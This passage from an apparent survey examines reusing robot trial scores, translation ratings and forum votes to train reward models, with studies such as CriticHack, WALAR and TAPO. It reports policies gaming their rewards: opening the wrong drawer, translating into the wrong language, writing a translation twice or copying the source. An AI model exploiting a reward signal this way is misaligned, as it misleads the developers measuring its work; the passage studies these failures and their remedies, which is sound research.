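| Before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

When fine-tuned on the two collections without the made-up failures, the model was much less accurate overall than it had been before any fine-tuning. The most likely reason is that it learned to give high scores to every robot outside RoboArena, because the demonstrations included no examples that deserved low scores.

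Adding the made-up failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the model trained without them did very slightly better. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures alone are too narrow for a general reward model, and the overall errors support this. But the RoboArena trials are the only part of the test in which a policy failed by itself, and tens of thousands of extra examples didn't help there. Both retrained models were trained on the RoboArena trials, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the human scores helped the models judge other robots.

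### A test built by the same pipeline

In the other 22 groups, the same pipeline made the training and test failures. Lee and colleagues kept the original task descriptions in the two sets separate, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising tasks. It could still learn patterns specific to the pipeline, such as where the cuts fall or which requirements GPT-5 mini treats as minor. It might even detect machine-written commands by their style and score them lower. Testing the model on the commands alone, without the video, would show how much this helps.

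The published errors suggest that the demonstration groups somewhat favor the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-5 mini, which planned and checked the made-up failures. Fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error by 0.23 on the demonstration groups, from 0.894 to 0.660, but by only 0.08 on RoboArena, from 0.847 to 0.768. GPT-5 mini came second of 22 models overall, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2. On RoboArena it was slightly less accurate than the untuned 8B model, but on the demonstration groups it was far more accurate, with an error of 0.683 against 0.894.

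Home advantage can't fully explain GPT-5 mini's results, because it also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena. It may be good at this kind of judgment. The fine-tuned 8B model had a lower error on RoboArena than any general model in the comparison. It had trained on thousands of trials from the same network of evaluators, so this is a good result on new tasks for a familiar robot.

The researchers also had a person check every test example. The checker watched the video and saw the instruction, the rubric, the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, then accepted or rejected the example. The researchers discarded the rejected examples, which should have removed most of the plainly wrong labels. A model is therefore unlikely to gain much on this test by repeating the pipeline's obvious mistakes.

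The human check is weaker evidence that people would have given the same scores unprompted, because someone who would have chosen a 3 may well accept a 4 after reading a plausible argument for it. Only one person checked each example, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. Discarding disputed examples also makes the test easier than the model's actual work. For instance, it would tend to remove the RoboArena trials in which a robot succeeded and then undid its success, while similar trials could remain in the training data. An accurate score on an artificial failure is also little evidence of how the model handles natural failures.

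The overall average also hides large differences between groups. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's error from 0.700 to 1.200 on a set of household tasks called Austin VIOLA, and from 1.085 to 1.394 on a two-armed robot from the University of Tokyo. Each of these groups had supplied fewer than 170 training examples. A shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the increases, because the error fell from 1.423 to 0.493 on another group that had supplied only 97.

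### Training robots on the scores

Lee and colleagues chose a five-point scale after trying different rewards in a simulator. Policies learned nearly as fast from a reward model's progress scores as from the simulator's own success signal, but much more slowly from a reward model that predicted only success or failure. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

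The researchers then trained a real robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. They started from a policy that had learned by imitation and was poor at both tasks. In separate training runs, the reward came from a person marking each attempt, from RoboReward 8B, or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. They tested each resulting policy 20 times per task:

| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
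|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot clearly improved with RoboReward, going from 1 success to 10 on the first task and from 2 to 16 on the second. The gap between RoboReward and the human reward was five successes on one task and two on the other, which could be due to chance with 20 trials each. Gemini sometimes made basic errors, such as giving a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it.

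The tasks and settings were new to RoboReward, but its training set included 3,826 examples from a large collection recorded on the same type of arm. The results are therefore good evidence about new tasks on a robot that is well represented in the training data. They don't show how RoboReward would perform on a robot like the two-armed one from Tokyo, for which fine-tuning had made the scores worse.

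### Comparing whole attempts

When a robot picks up a marker, drops it and picks it up again, its progress is hard to score. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026; not the Liang of the survey) built a reward model around this observation in *ROBOMETER*. They collected more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. Some are failed attempts without scores, which can't be used to teach the model to predict progress but can still serve as the worse attempt in a comparison.

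Robometer learns from three kinds of pair:

- A successful attempt and a failed one at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores. RoboArena's human scores serve here too.
- Two attempts at different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The attempt that matches the instruction is the better one, and the other counts as zero progress.
- A successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

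The model is trained on the sum of three losses, for picking the better attempt, estimating progress at each frame and recognising success. For a successful demonstration, the correct progress at frame t of T is taken to be t/T, so the task counts as half done halfway through the video, even if the robot is still reaching for a cup. One part of the network compares two videos and picks the better one, while another produces the progress scores used as rewards to train a policy. Comparisons improve the progress scores only through the parts of the network that both share.

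To test this, the researchers recorded 976 new attempts at three institutions and measured how well each model ranked the failed, mediocre and successful ones. A rank correlation of 1 would be perfect, and guessing would give 0. Trained on progress alone, Robometer scored 0.31. Adding comparisons that excluded failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and including the failures raised it to 0.64. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so part of its lead comes from its method and the rest from its larger, more varied data.

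Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also used both reward models to train a real robot that began with a 20% success rate. It reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward 4B. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake.

### Rewarding the wrong drawer

Robometer has the same weakness in a less visible form. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's predicted probability of success as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. With RoboReward 8B as the reward model, success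 rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points.

The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Before training, Robometer had an 85% chance of scoring a random success above a random failure. But only 17% of the failures were wrong-drawer ones, and against those the chance was 54%, little better than a coin toss. The overall figure is an average of the two kinds:

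0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% = 85%.

Most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to spot, so they kept the average high.

The penalty for straying from the starting policy explains why both outcomes increased. With that penalty, the ideal trained policy changes how often each outcome happens according to

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β),

where β is the price of straying. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve nothing, with average scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. If every attempt scores its group's average and β is 0.5, the new shares are about 30%, 25% and 45%. The wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than success in order to become more common. It only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces.

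The effect also appeared on a physical arm running the policies trained in simulation. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of 120 trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, so the success rate alone would have hidden the problem. Luo and colleagues found a remedy that needs no new labels. They rendered each simulated attempt again with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, and had Robometer score that version. Wrong-drawer failures then stayed close to their starting rate, and success rose by about as much as with the simulator's own reward. The method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene.

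RoboReward's changed instructions should have taught the model to recognize a wrong object, but they didn't. The prompts used to write those instructions may help explain why. For a score of 1, the prompts suggest a command involving a completely different object. For scores of 3 and 4, they forbid switching to another object of the same kind, such as an upper cabinet door. The pipeline therefore produced many commands about obviously different objects, and probably few about the drawer next to the correct one.

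### More recordings with the same assumptions

Robometer was trained on over twenty times as many recordings as RoboReward, but Liang, Lin and colleagues warn that more data does not remove the assumptions built into labels. A model may learn no more about a subtle failure from a million successful demonstrations than from a thousand. If the labels equate progress with elapsed time, more of them will reinforce that assumption. Labels from another model can also carry over its errors, and a test built with a related model may contain the same errors.

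For their survey, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested RoboReward 4B and Robometer on 1,117 videos of real robots. Both did well on a common check of whether a model's scores rise steadily during successful videos, but a score based only on elapsed time would pass that check perfectly. The researchers therefore also looked at moments when a robot undid some of its progress, for instance by dropping something. RoboReward's score fell at 4% of those moments and Robometer's at 26%. This test was harder for RoboReward, which learned to grade finished attempts on a coarse scale, than for a model trained to follow progress. Real accidents, such as dropping a cup, also differ from Robometer's reversed videos because the events happen in their normal order.

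Robometer and RoboReward were more useful for sorting finished attempts. Each model's highest-scoring tenth of attempts contained about twice the usual share of complete successes, which would help a developer choose recordings for a policy to imitate. But the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol was better at ranking finished attempts at the same task, with a correlation of 0.70 with the true order, compared with 0.47 for Robometer and 0.31 for RoboReward. The survey found none of the 27 evaluators reliable enough to reward a policy from moment to moment.

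## Translation quality ratings used as rewards

Translation ratings have been repurposed twice, while RoboArena's scores were repurposed once, from comparing policies to training a reward model. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs competitions in which people rate the entrants' translations to find the best system. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes how researchers then use these ratings to train automatic metrics, which are models that predict how people would rate a translation. Developers now use these metrics as reward models. For example, Google trained its TranslateGemma models on rewards that included the metric MetricX-24, according to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026).

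### Two ways to score a translation

WMT's older ratings are *direct assessments*. A rater, usually not an expert, scores each translation from 0 to 100. These ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs. Raters use the scale differently, so metric developers often convert each score into its distance from that rater's average, measured in standard deviations. If one rater averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, then a 60 from the first and an 85 from the second both become +1.

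Since 2020, WMT has also collected scores using *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). Professional translators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error adds 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7. A perfect translation scores 0, and for years the worst possible score was 25. *xCOMET* (2023) notes that researchers increasingly prefer MQM to direct assessment. But MQM takes much more time and money, and WMT has MQM scores for only a few language pairs.

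An overall impression and a count of errors are answers to different questions. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained the same metric on each kind of label and checked how often it ordered pairs of new translations as the professionals' MQM scores did:

| Training labels | English to German | English to Spanish | Japanese to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessments only | 50.4% | 68.5% | 54.5% |
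| MQM only | 54.7% | 68.8% | 56.4% |
| Direct assessments, then MQM | 55.4% | 69.1% | 57.9% |

The measure counts ties, so guessing would not score 50%. Training on the other question lowered the score by about four points for German and by almost nothing for Spanish. The cheap labels still helped, because the metric did best when it was trained on them first and then on the professionals' labels. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

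### How COMET and MetricX learn from the ratings

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, introduced one of the most widely used metrics. COMET reads the source text, the translation and a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. A language model already trained on many languages turns each text into a list of numbers. COMET multiplies and subtracts these lists element by element to bring out where the translation differs from the other two texts, and a small network converts the result into a score. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over all the rated translations:

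loss = (predicted score − human score)²

Rei and colleagues also turned WMT's direct assessments into pairs of better and worse translations, using only pairs whose scores differed by more than 25 points. A model trained on these pairs agreed with people more often than two models trained on other kinds of label in seven of eight language pairs with English as the source. But the test pairs were made in the same way, so only this model had been trained on the task being tested.

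Developers now usually train COMET in two stages, first on direct assessments and then on MQM scores. MetricX is trained in the same order but uses a much larger language model, with 13 billion parameters. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, found that the second stage made the metric worse at judging translations in languages that have no MQM scores. Mixing in one direct assessment for every four MQM scores reversed most of this decline. They also excluded the 2021 ratings of translations into English because training on them made the metric worse, and most of the 2022 ones because the quality of crowdsourced ratings had been declining.

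Competition entries also contain too few examples of some serious failures to be sufficient training data. Juraska and colleagues therefore made bad translations artificially, much as RoboReward's developers made failed robot attempts. They used empty strings, random words, fluent sentences taken from elsewhere, and translations with the end cut off. All of these examples were either empty or in the target language. The metric scored a complete translation above a shortened one 69% of the time before these additions (and the extra direct assessments) and 96% of the time afterwards.

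### A test on biomedical text

WMT's organisers had described trained metrics as "not only better, but also robust to different domains". In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) suspected that WMT's tests made the metrics look better than they were, because WMT often uses the same kinds of text, such as news, from year to year. To test this, they had linguists with medical experience make about 25,000 new MQM judgments of biomedical translations from 21 competition entrants, covering 11 language directions.

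Zouhar and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that a metric orders as people do minus the share it orders the other way. A metric's τ on biomedical text can't be compared directly with its τ on WMT text, because one set may be harder to judge than the other. For example, 72% of the biomedical segments had no errors, compared with 45% of WMT's. They therefore measured each metric's lead over simple measures such as BLEU, which count the words or characters a translation shares with the reference and aren't trained on ratings.

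On WMT text, the metrics trained on WMT labels had a large lead. On biomedical text, their lead was much smaller, and they sometimes fell behind. Metrics that used a language model but no WMT ratings showed no such drop. The researchers also gave COMET's underlying language model extra training on biomedical text. This improved BERTScore, which uses the same language model without training on ratings, but not COMET. The weakness therefore seems to come from the ratings rather than from the language model's knowledge of medicine. This reasoning assumes that word overlap is equally informative in both kinds of text. The researchers also tested only one new domain.

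Most of what COMET learned from the old WMT labels still carried over to biomedical text, where it remained the best metric in absolute terms. When the researchers retrained it for three language directions, one pass through each set of WMT labels raised its τ from 0.07 to 0.28 on biomedical text and from 0.12 to 0.33 on WMT text.

New labels from the right domain helped further, but only modestly. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgments, by annotators paid $27.50 to $37.50 an hour, raised COMET's τ from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. If there were no ties, these figures would mean that COMET ordered about 64%, 66% and 66.5% of pairs correctly. The first 1,000 judgments produced over 60% of the gain from all 6,000. This fits a shift in inputs, since the annotators were answering nearly the same question as WMT's professionals.

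*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) compared translations that models produced with and without a note about the audience, such as "a casual, sarcastic message between female friends". With that note, the French translation used the informal *tu* instead of the formal *vous*. A language-model judge, whose ratings the researchers had checked against those of native speakers, preferred the translations written for their audience. But xCOMET, a later relative of COMET that also marks errors, gave them lower scores on average in all five languages. For 21% to 50% of all sentences in informal text, such as conversations and social media posts, the judge preferred the translation made with the note while xCOMET preferred the one made without it. xCOMET's input did not include the audience. It did include a reference translation for each sentence, and many of these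 references were rather formal.

### Rewarding the wrong language

All these tests used translations produced without regard to the metric. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a metric. They wanted to improve translation into languages for which few human translations exist, so they had no references to compare with. They used MetricX-24 in its reference-free mode, which scores a translation using only the source text, as the sole reward for LLaMAX3-8B, an open language model that translates among about 100 languages.

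Before training, 7.7% of the model's translations were in the wrong language. After training, 92.4% were.

MetricX-24's input doesn't include the name of the language that the user asked for. In one example, where the user wanted Chinese, MetricX-24 gave a Korean translation −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0, the equivalent of about two minor errors. An English paraphrase of the English source scored −3.08. WMT's raters presumably had few occasions to penalise a competition entry for being in the wrong language, and the artificial bad translations included no examples of it. People would consider the requested language an obvious part of the question, but nothing in the metric's input or its extra training examples made it explicit. (MetricX-25 does receive the names of both languages. Its developers added them so that it could handle dialects and text that should stay untranslated.)

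The training method can turn even a small error of this kind into a strong incentive. For each source sentence, the policy writes eight translations. Training then compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose seven translations are in Chinese and get the same reward, while the eighth is in Korean and gets a slightly higher one. The Korean translation has an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the others has about −0.4. These values are the same whether the Korean translation is ahead by three points or by a tenth of a point, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The update makes Korean more likely.

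Liu and colleagues found other ways in which policies exploited the metric. Some left out part of the source or added sentences that weren't in it. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write its translation twice. MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first one matched perfectly. The small model eventually did this every time, while the larger models never did.

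### A reward in three parts

To block these exploits, Liu and colleagues developed a method called WALAR, which adds two checks to the metric. The reward is

−25 if the translation is in the wrong language, and otherwise MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score.

A separate language-identification model makes the first check. For the second, a multilingual model matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision is the number of matches divided by the length of the translation, and recall is the number of matches divided by the length of the source. The alignment score combines them:

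alignment = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a source has 10 words and a translation matches all of them but adds 10 unmatched words. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its alignment score is 0.67. Without the padding, it would score 1. With the weight of 20, the padded translation loses 6.7 points, more than the deduction for a major error on the MQM scale. A translation that covers only half of the source loses the same amount.

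The alignment check meant that a policy could now gain reward by leaving some words untranslated, because copied source words match themselves very well. Liu and colleagues added a tool that detects passages in another language within a sentence and masks them before the reward is computed.

They then trained LLaMAX3-8B with different parts of the reward. In this table, spBLEU measures overlap with a human reference, and xCOMET's score is set to the minimum when the language is wrong. Both scores are averages for translations out of seven languages:

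| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three parts | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The human references averaged 62 tokens. The language check stopped the collapse, but only the full reward brought the length close to that of a human translation.

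Across 1,414 language directions, training with the full reward raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5. Its average score from Gemini 3 Flash, which Liu and colleagues used as an independent judge, rose from 57.3 to 67.0. Some of this gain came from producing fewer translations in the wrong language, which got the lowest possible score here too. But if their share fell by about three percentage points, as in the table, that explains at most about three of the ten points. Human judges preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and the original model's in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

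The improvement is therefore real, at least for these two directions. It was smaller for another starting model, Qwen3-8B, whose spBLEU rose by only half a point. The trained LLaMAX still overlapped less with the references than NLLB-200, an older and much smaller system built specifically for translation, which scored 24.3.

Liu and colleagues also used the same reward to select training data. They had the original LLaMAX write 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to imitate it. This raised spBLEU to 18.8, achieving about 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The method gives the model much less opportunity to move towards text that the metric misjudges, but it also raised the xCOMET score less than reinforcement learning did.

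### Copying the source unnoticed

A policy can exploit a translation metric even when translation is only one step in a larger task. *TAPO* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to translate mathematics problems into English and then solve them, with separate rewards for the translation and the answer. When xCOMET supplied the translation reward, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to copy the problem in its original language. Gemini's ratings of the model's translations fell from 84 to 51 out of 100 for those from German and from 8 to 0 for those from Swahili.

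This barely showed in the model's final answers. The model solved 76.2% of the problems, about the same as the 76.5% it solved when the reward came from CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that doesn't use reference translations. In Swahili, the model trained with xCOMET solved 45.3% of the problems, more than the 40.9% solved by a model trained without any translation reward.

xCOMET did not always have this effect. A Llama model of the same size, trained with the same reward, produced much better translations than before and did not collapse. CometKiwi improved the Qwen model's average translation rating from 67 to 74, and ChrF++, a simple measure of overlap with a reference, raised it to 75. Which metric invites copying, and which policy discovers it, evidently depends on more than the ratings behind the metric. Looking at a sample of the translations would have been a quick way to find out.

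### Judging a system with the metric that trained it

The wrong-language outputs were easy to spot once someone checked the language. Another distortion is harder to detect because developers usually measure progress in translation with the same family of metrics they use as rewards. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines *metric interference* as using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it.

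In the main experiment, a model wrote 20 translations of each sentence and COMET helped choose among them. For English to Chinese, this raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered ChrF, another measure of overlap with a reference, from 43.2 to 39.8. Some of the improvement may be real, since people in earlier studies preferred translations chosen this way. But once COMET had helped choose the translations, its scores could no longer be interpreted in the same way. Where ChrF was unchanged, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Between systems that had not used COMET, a difference of that size would normally mean people preferred the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

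Switching to another metric for evaluation, the standard advice, has limited benefit because many metrics are trained on similar ratings with similar language models and can make the same mistakes. In WMT's 2024 competition, a system that used COMET to choose its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to the human raters. Pombal and colleagues checked how well different metrics reproduced the human rankings of this system against its competitors. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820, so switching to either of the other two would not have helped. Their correction uses the scores of several other metrics to predict the score COMET would have given. Among the strongest systems, it raised agreement with the human rankings only from 0.678 to 0.685.

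Pombal and colleagues studied metrics used to choose translations or training data. They did not study metrics used as rewards in reinforcement learning. They expect interference to be strongest when a metric picks the final translation, and they found weaker effects when it only selected training data.

WALAR provides some evidence that reinforcement learning inflates the scores of learned metrics too. When Liu and colleagues trained with only MetricX and the language check, the resulting model scored higher on xCOMET than the one trained with the full method, although its overlap with human references was lower than before training. They also tried different weights for the alignment score, and the best weight was 0 according to MetricX, 5 according to xCOMET and 20 according to spBLEU. They chose 20 because training might have inflated the scores of the two learned metrics. For the same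 reason, the results from Gemini and the human judges are better evidence for WALAR than its xCOMET score.

### A small metric against large models

None of this means that general-purpose models make better translation judges. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers who build reward models have largely ignored the work on metrics, and tested an old metric on one of their benchmarks. The task is to pick which of two translations people rated higher, and these results are for the hard examples, where the human ratings were close:

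| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi has 550 million parameters, less than a fiftieth of Aya's 32 billion. It did about as well as the better of the two large models on translations into German, and beat both on translations into Chinese. On translations into English, it scored 12 and 18 points below GPT-4o, presumably because the large models had learned more about good English from ordinary text than CometKiwi did from ratings.

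Both of the larger models date from 2024, and newer ones have probably changed the comparison. Merx and colleagues cite results from WMT's 2025 evaluation in which language-model judges matched human judgments more closely than COMET or MetricX did on the harder test sets. So did ChrF, which is not trained on ratings. Training on old ratings can still produce a cheap, competent judge for some languages, but it may no longer be the best one available.

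A high score on such a benchmark is also weak evidence that a metric will stay reliable when used as a reward. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for video subtitles to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of a weaker model, and it identified the preferred translation 99.5% of the time. But the policy they trained on its scores learned to add text with no basis in the source, and it translated worse than a model trained simply to imitate GPT-4o. To address this, they kept retraining the reward model on the policy's latest translations, always treating the stronger translator's version as better, which required no new human labels.

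## Forum votes used to train reward models

WMT asks its raters how good a translation is, whereas forum users vote without being asked to compare answers. They vote to move good answers up the page and poor ones down, often without reading every answer, and an upvote can mean that an answer was correct or merely funny. However, the votes are plentiful and, apart from licences, free for developers to collect. The largest study used StackExchange, a network of more than 170 question-and-answer boards, the biggest of which cover programming and mathematics.

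### From votes to preference pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each StackExchange answer a score:

score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total got a score of −1. The researchers then picked two differently scored answers to the same question and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred.

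Suppose the asker accepted an answer with 7 votes, and another answer has 30. The accepted answer scores log2(8) + 1 = 4. The other scores log2(31), which is 4.95 and rounds to 5, so it is labelled as better even though the asker didn't choose it. The accepted answer would have scored higher than an answer with up to 10 votes. It would have tied with one that had 11 to 21, and tied answers don't form a pair. The asker's acceptance adds one point, which is about what an answer gains when its votes double.

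The asker knows whether an answer solved the problem, while other readers know whether it was useful to them. Any score that combines acceptance and votes therefore has to give each a weight. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) subtracts downvotes from upvotes and counts acceptance as one more upvote, so the same two answers would score 8 and 30.

Both rules discard the size of the gap once they have formed a pair. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, kept it by training towards a probability instead of a plain "A is better":

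P(A preferred to B) = (votes for A + 1) / (votes for A + votes for B + 2)

If one answer has 101 votes and the other has 9, the probability that the first is preferred is 0.91; with 15 votes against 14, it is 0.52. These probabilities were used to train a policy directly on Reddit comments, without a separate reward model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat its starting version in 52% of comparisons, compared with 42% when it was trained on pairs without the probabilities. For a smaller model, the difference was within the margin of error. The formula treats each vote as a choice between the two answers, although a reader can upvote both.

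The size of the vote gap seems to matter less for reward models. Wang and colleagues trained one model on pairs separated by only 1 or 2 votes and another on pairs separated by at least 11. The two models predicted people's choices between chatbot answers about equally well (63.1% and 62.5%). The model trained on close votes scored five points lower than the other on a second test and four points higher on a third. Close votes produce more wrong labels, but random errors largely cancel out over enough pairs.

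### Early answers and visible scores

An answer's votes depend on both its quality and how many people saw it. If 1,000 people see one answer and 5% upvote it, it gets 50 votes. If 200 people see a better answer and 10% upvote it, it gets 20, so a label based on vote counts ranks the worse answer higher. Answers posted early have more time to collect votes, and forums tend to show high-scoring answers first, which brings them still more readers. These errors consistently favour answers that more people saw, so they don't cancel out across a dataset.

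Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford (2023) tried to limit this in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities. They kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was written no earlier than the other, because an earlier comment's lead may come from having had more time to collect votes.

The rule removes the head start that earlier comments have, but a later comment may still have gained visibility by appearing when more people were online. Reddit also displays the scores, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high one. The Stanford researchers warn that the labels may therefore differ from the result of a vote in which nobody saw the scores. The rule also excludes every case in which the first answer was the best.

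Even with timestamps taken into account, voters don't necessarily prefer the more factual comment, and most comments in the dataset cite no sources. The researchers chose well-moderated communities, which contain few examples of toxic content, and they advise against using the labels to teach a model to avoid harm.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on all 18 communities predicted 72% to 73% of the held-out labels correctly. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% depending on the community. The researchers expected poor accuracy on communities unrelated to the training data, such as a car forum for a model trained on cooking data.

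### Votes first, purpose-made labels second

Askell and colleagues trained preference models on forum votes before fine-tuning them on a small set of purpose-made labels. They called this earlier stage, which followed ordinary language-model training, *preference model pretraining*. It used 5.8 million pairs from StackExchange, 1.1 million from Reddit, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, they treated the restored version of a page as better than the vandalised one.

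They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics. The extra stage clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters when they were fine-tuned on 500 pairs, but it helped less with 5,000. These results were the first signs that votes could reduce the number of purpose-made labels a developer needs.

The researchers also tested whether the votes themselves helped, or only the additional text. Training a model to imitate the preferred texts, without comparing them with the others, made almost no difference. Training it only to make the comparisons often gave worse results than skipping the stage, but doing both together helped. Askell and colleagues suspected that comparisons alone teach superficial cues such as length, and that having to reproduce the text makes the model attend to its content.

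Training on forum votes transferred better when it taught the model less about ranking. The version that worked best taught the model to tag the preferred text "good" and the other "bad", judging each text separately. This raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. To test why, the researchers trained models on an arbitrary ranking of symbols and then fine-tuned them on a different ranking. The more the two rankings differed, the less the earlier training helped, and beyond a certain point it did harm. Training on a forum's ranking can also help less or do harm if the forum's users value different things from the people a policy will serve.

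Developers still use votes this way. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a model for replying to people who seek mental-health support. Developers trained the model first on 4,390 pairs, most or all of them based on Reddit votes, and then on human labels. *GRAM* (2025) instead prepares a reward model without votes, by training it to write pairs of responses before training it on preferences.

### Answers that no forum member wrote

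Forum users voted on text that people wrote, but most reward models must judge text from language models. A reward model trained on these votes can do this poorly. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on StackExchange votes, then tested it on pairs of answers that language models had written to difficult research questions. It agreed with the majority of human judges on 38.3% of the pairs.

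Guessing would have scored 50%, and random noise in the votes would have pulled the result towards 50%, so the model must have learned something misleading about these answers. For instance, the judges preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's in 94% of pairs, but the reward model agreed with them in only 28%. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to differences in style between human and machine writing, noisy votes, and a lack of irrelevant answers in the training data.

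They added training pairs constructed so that they knew which answer was better. In some pairs, ChatGPT answered the same question with and without search results. In others, one answer was a copy with its facts deliberately corrupted. Adding only off-topic answers from other forum threads left agreement at 34.2%. Also adding the ChatGPT pairs raised it to 56.5%, and all the additions together raised it to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%. The training data apparently needed machine-written answers on both sides of a comparison.

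If machine-written replies always lose in the training pairs, a reward model can learn to recognise machine writing instead of judging quality. *LLUMI* added pairs of this kind, always ranking a popular human comment above its own model's reply. On a different kind of question, Rosset's annotators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the top-voted human one 57% of the time.

The same shift arises when votes on amateur fiction train judges of machine-written stories. *LitBench* (2025) provides heavily filtered votes from a Reddit community where users write stories to prompts. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge that predicts Reddit votes to compare stories by language models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes its vote-trained judge as a model of the order implied by the votes, rather than of what a person would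 say if asked.

### A mathematics board as a teacher

Rosset's reward model was tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, wanted to know what votes could teach much larger models. They began by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. This table gives its accuracy on four tests, with an existing open reward model, ArmoRM, for comparison:

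| Training data | Chatbot users' choices | Correct against incorrect answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.4% |

RewardBench and RM-Bench both mix conversation, reasoning and safety. StackExchange did best of the three forums on every test, and its results were fairly close to ArmoRM's or better. Wang and colleagues credit its strict moderation. When they used another reward model to discard pairs whose labels conflicted with its scores, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for StackExchange. Besides mistakes, this filter removes any genuine preference that conflicts with the other model's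 scores.

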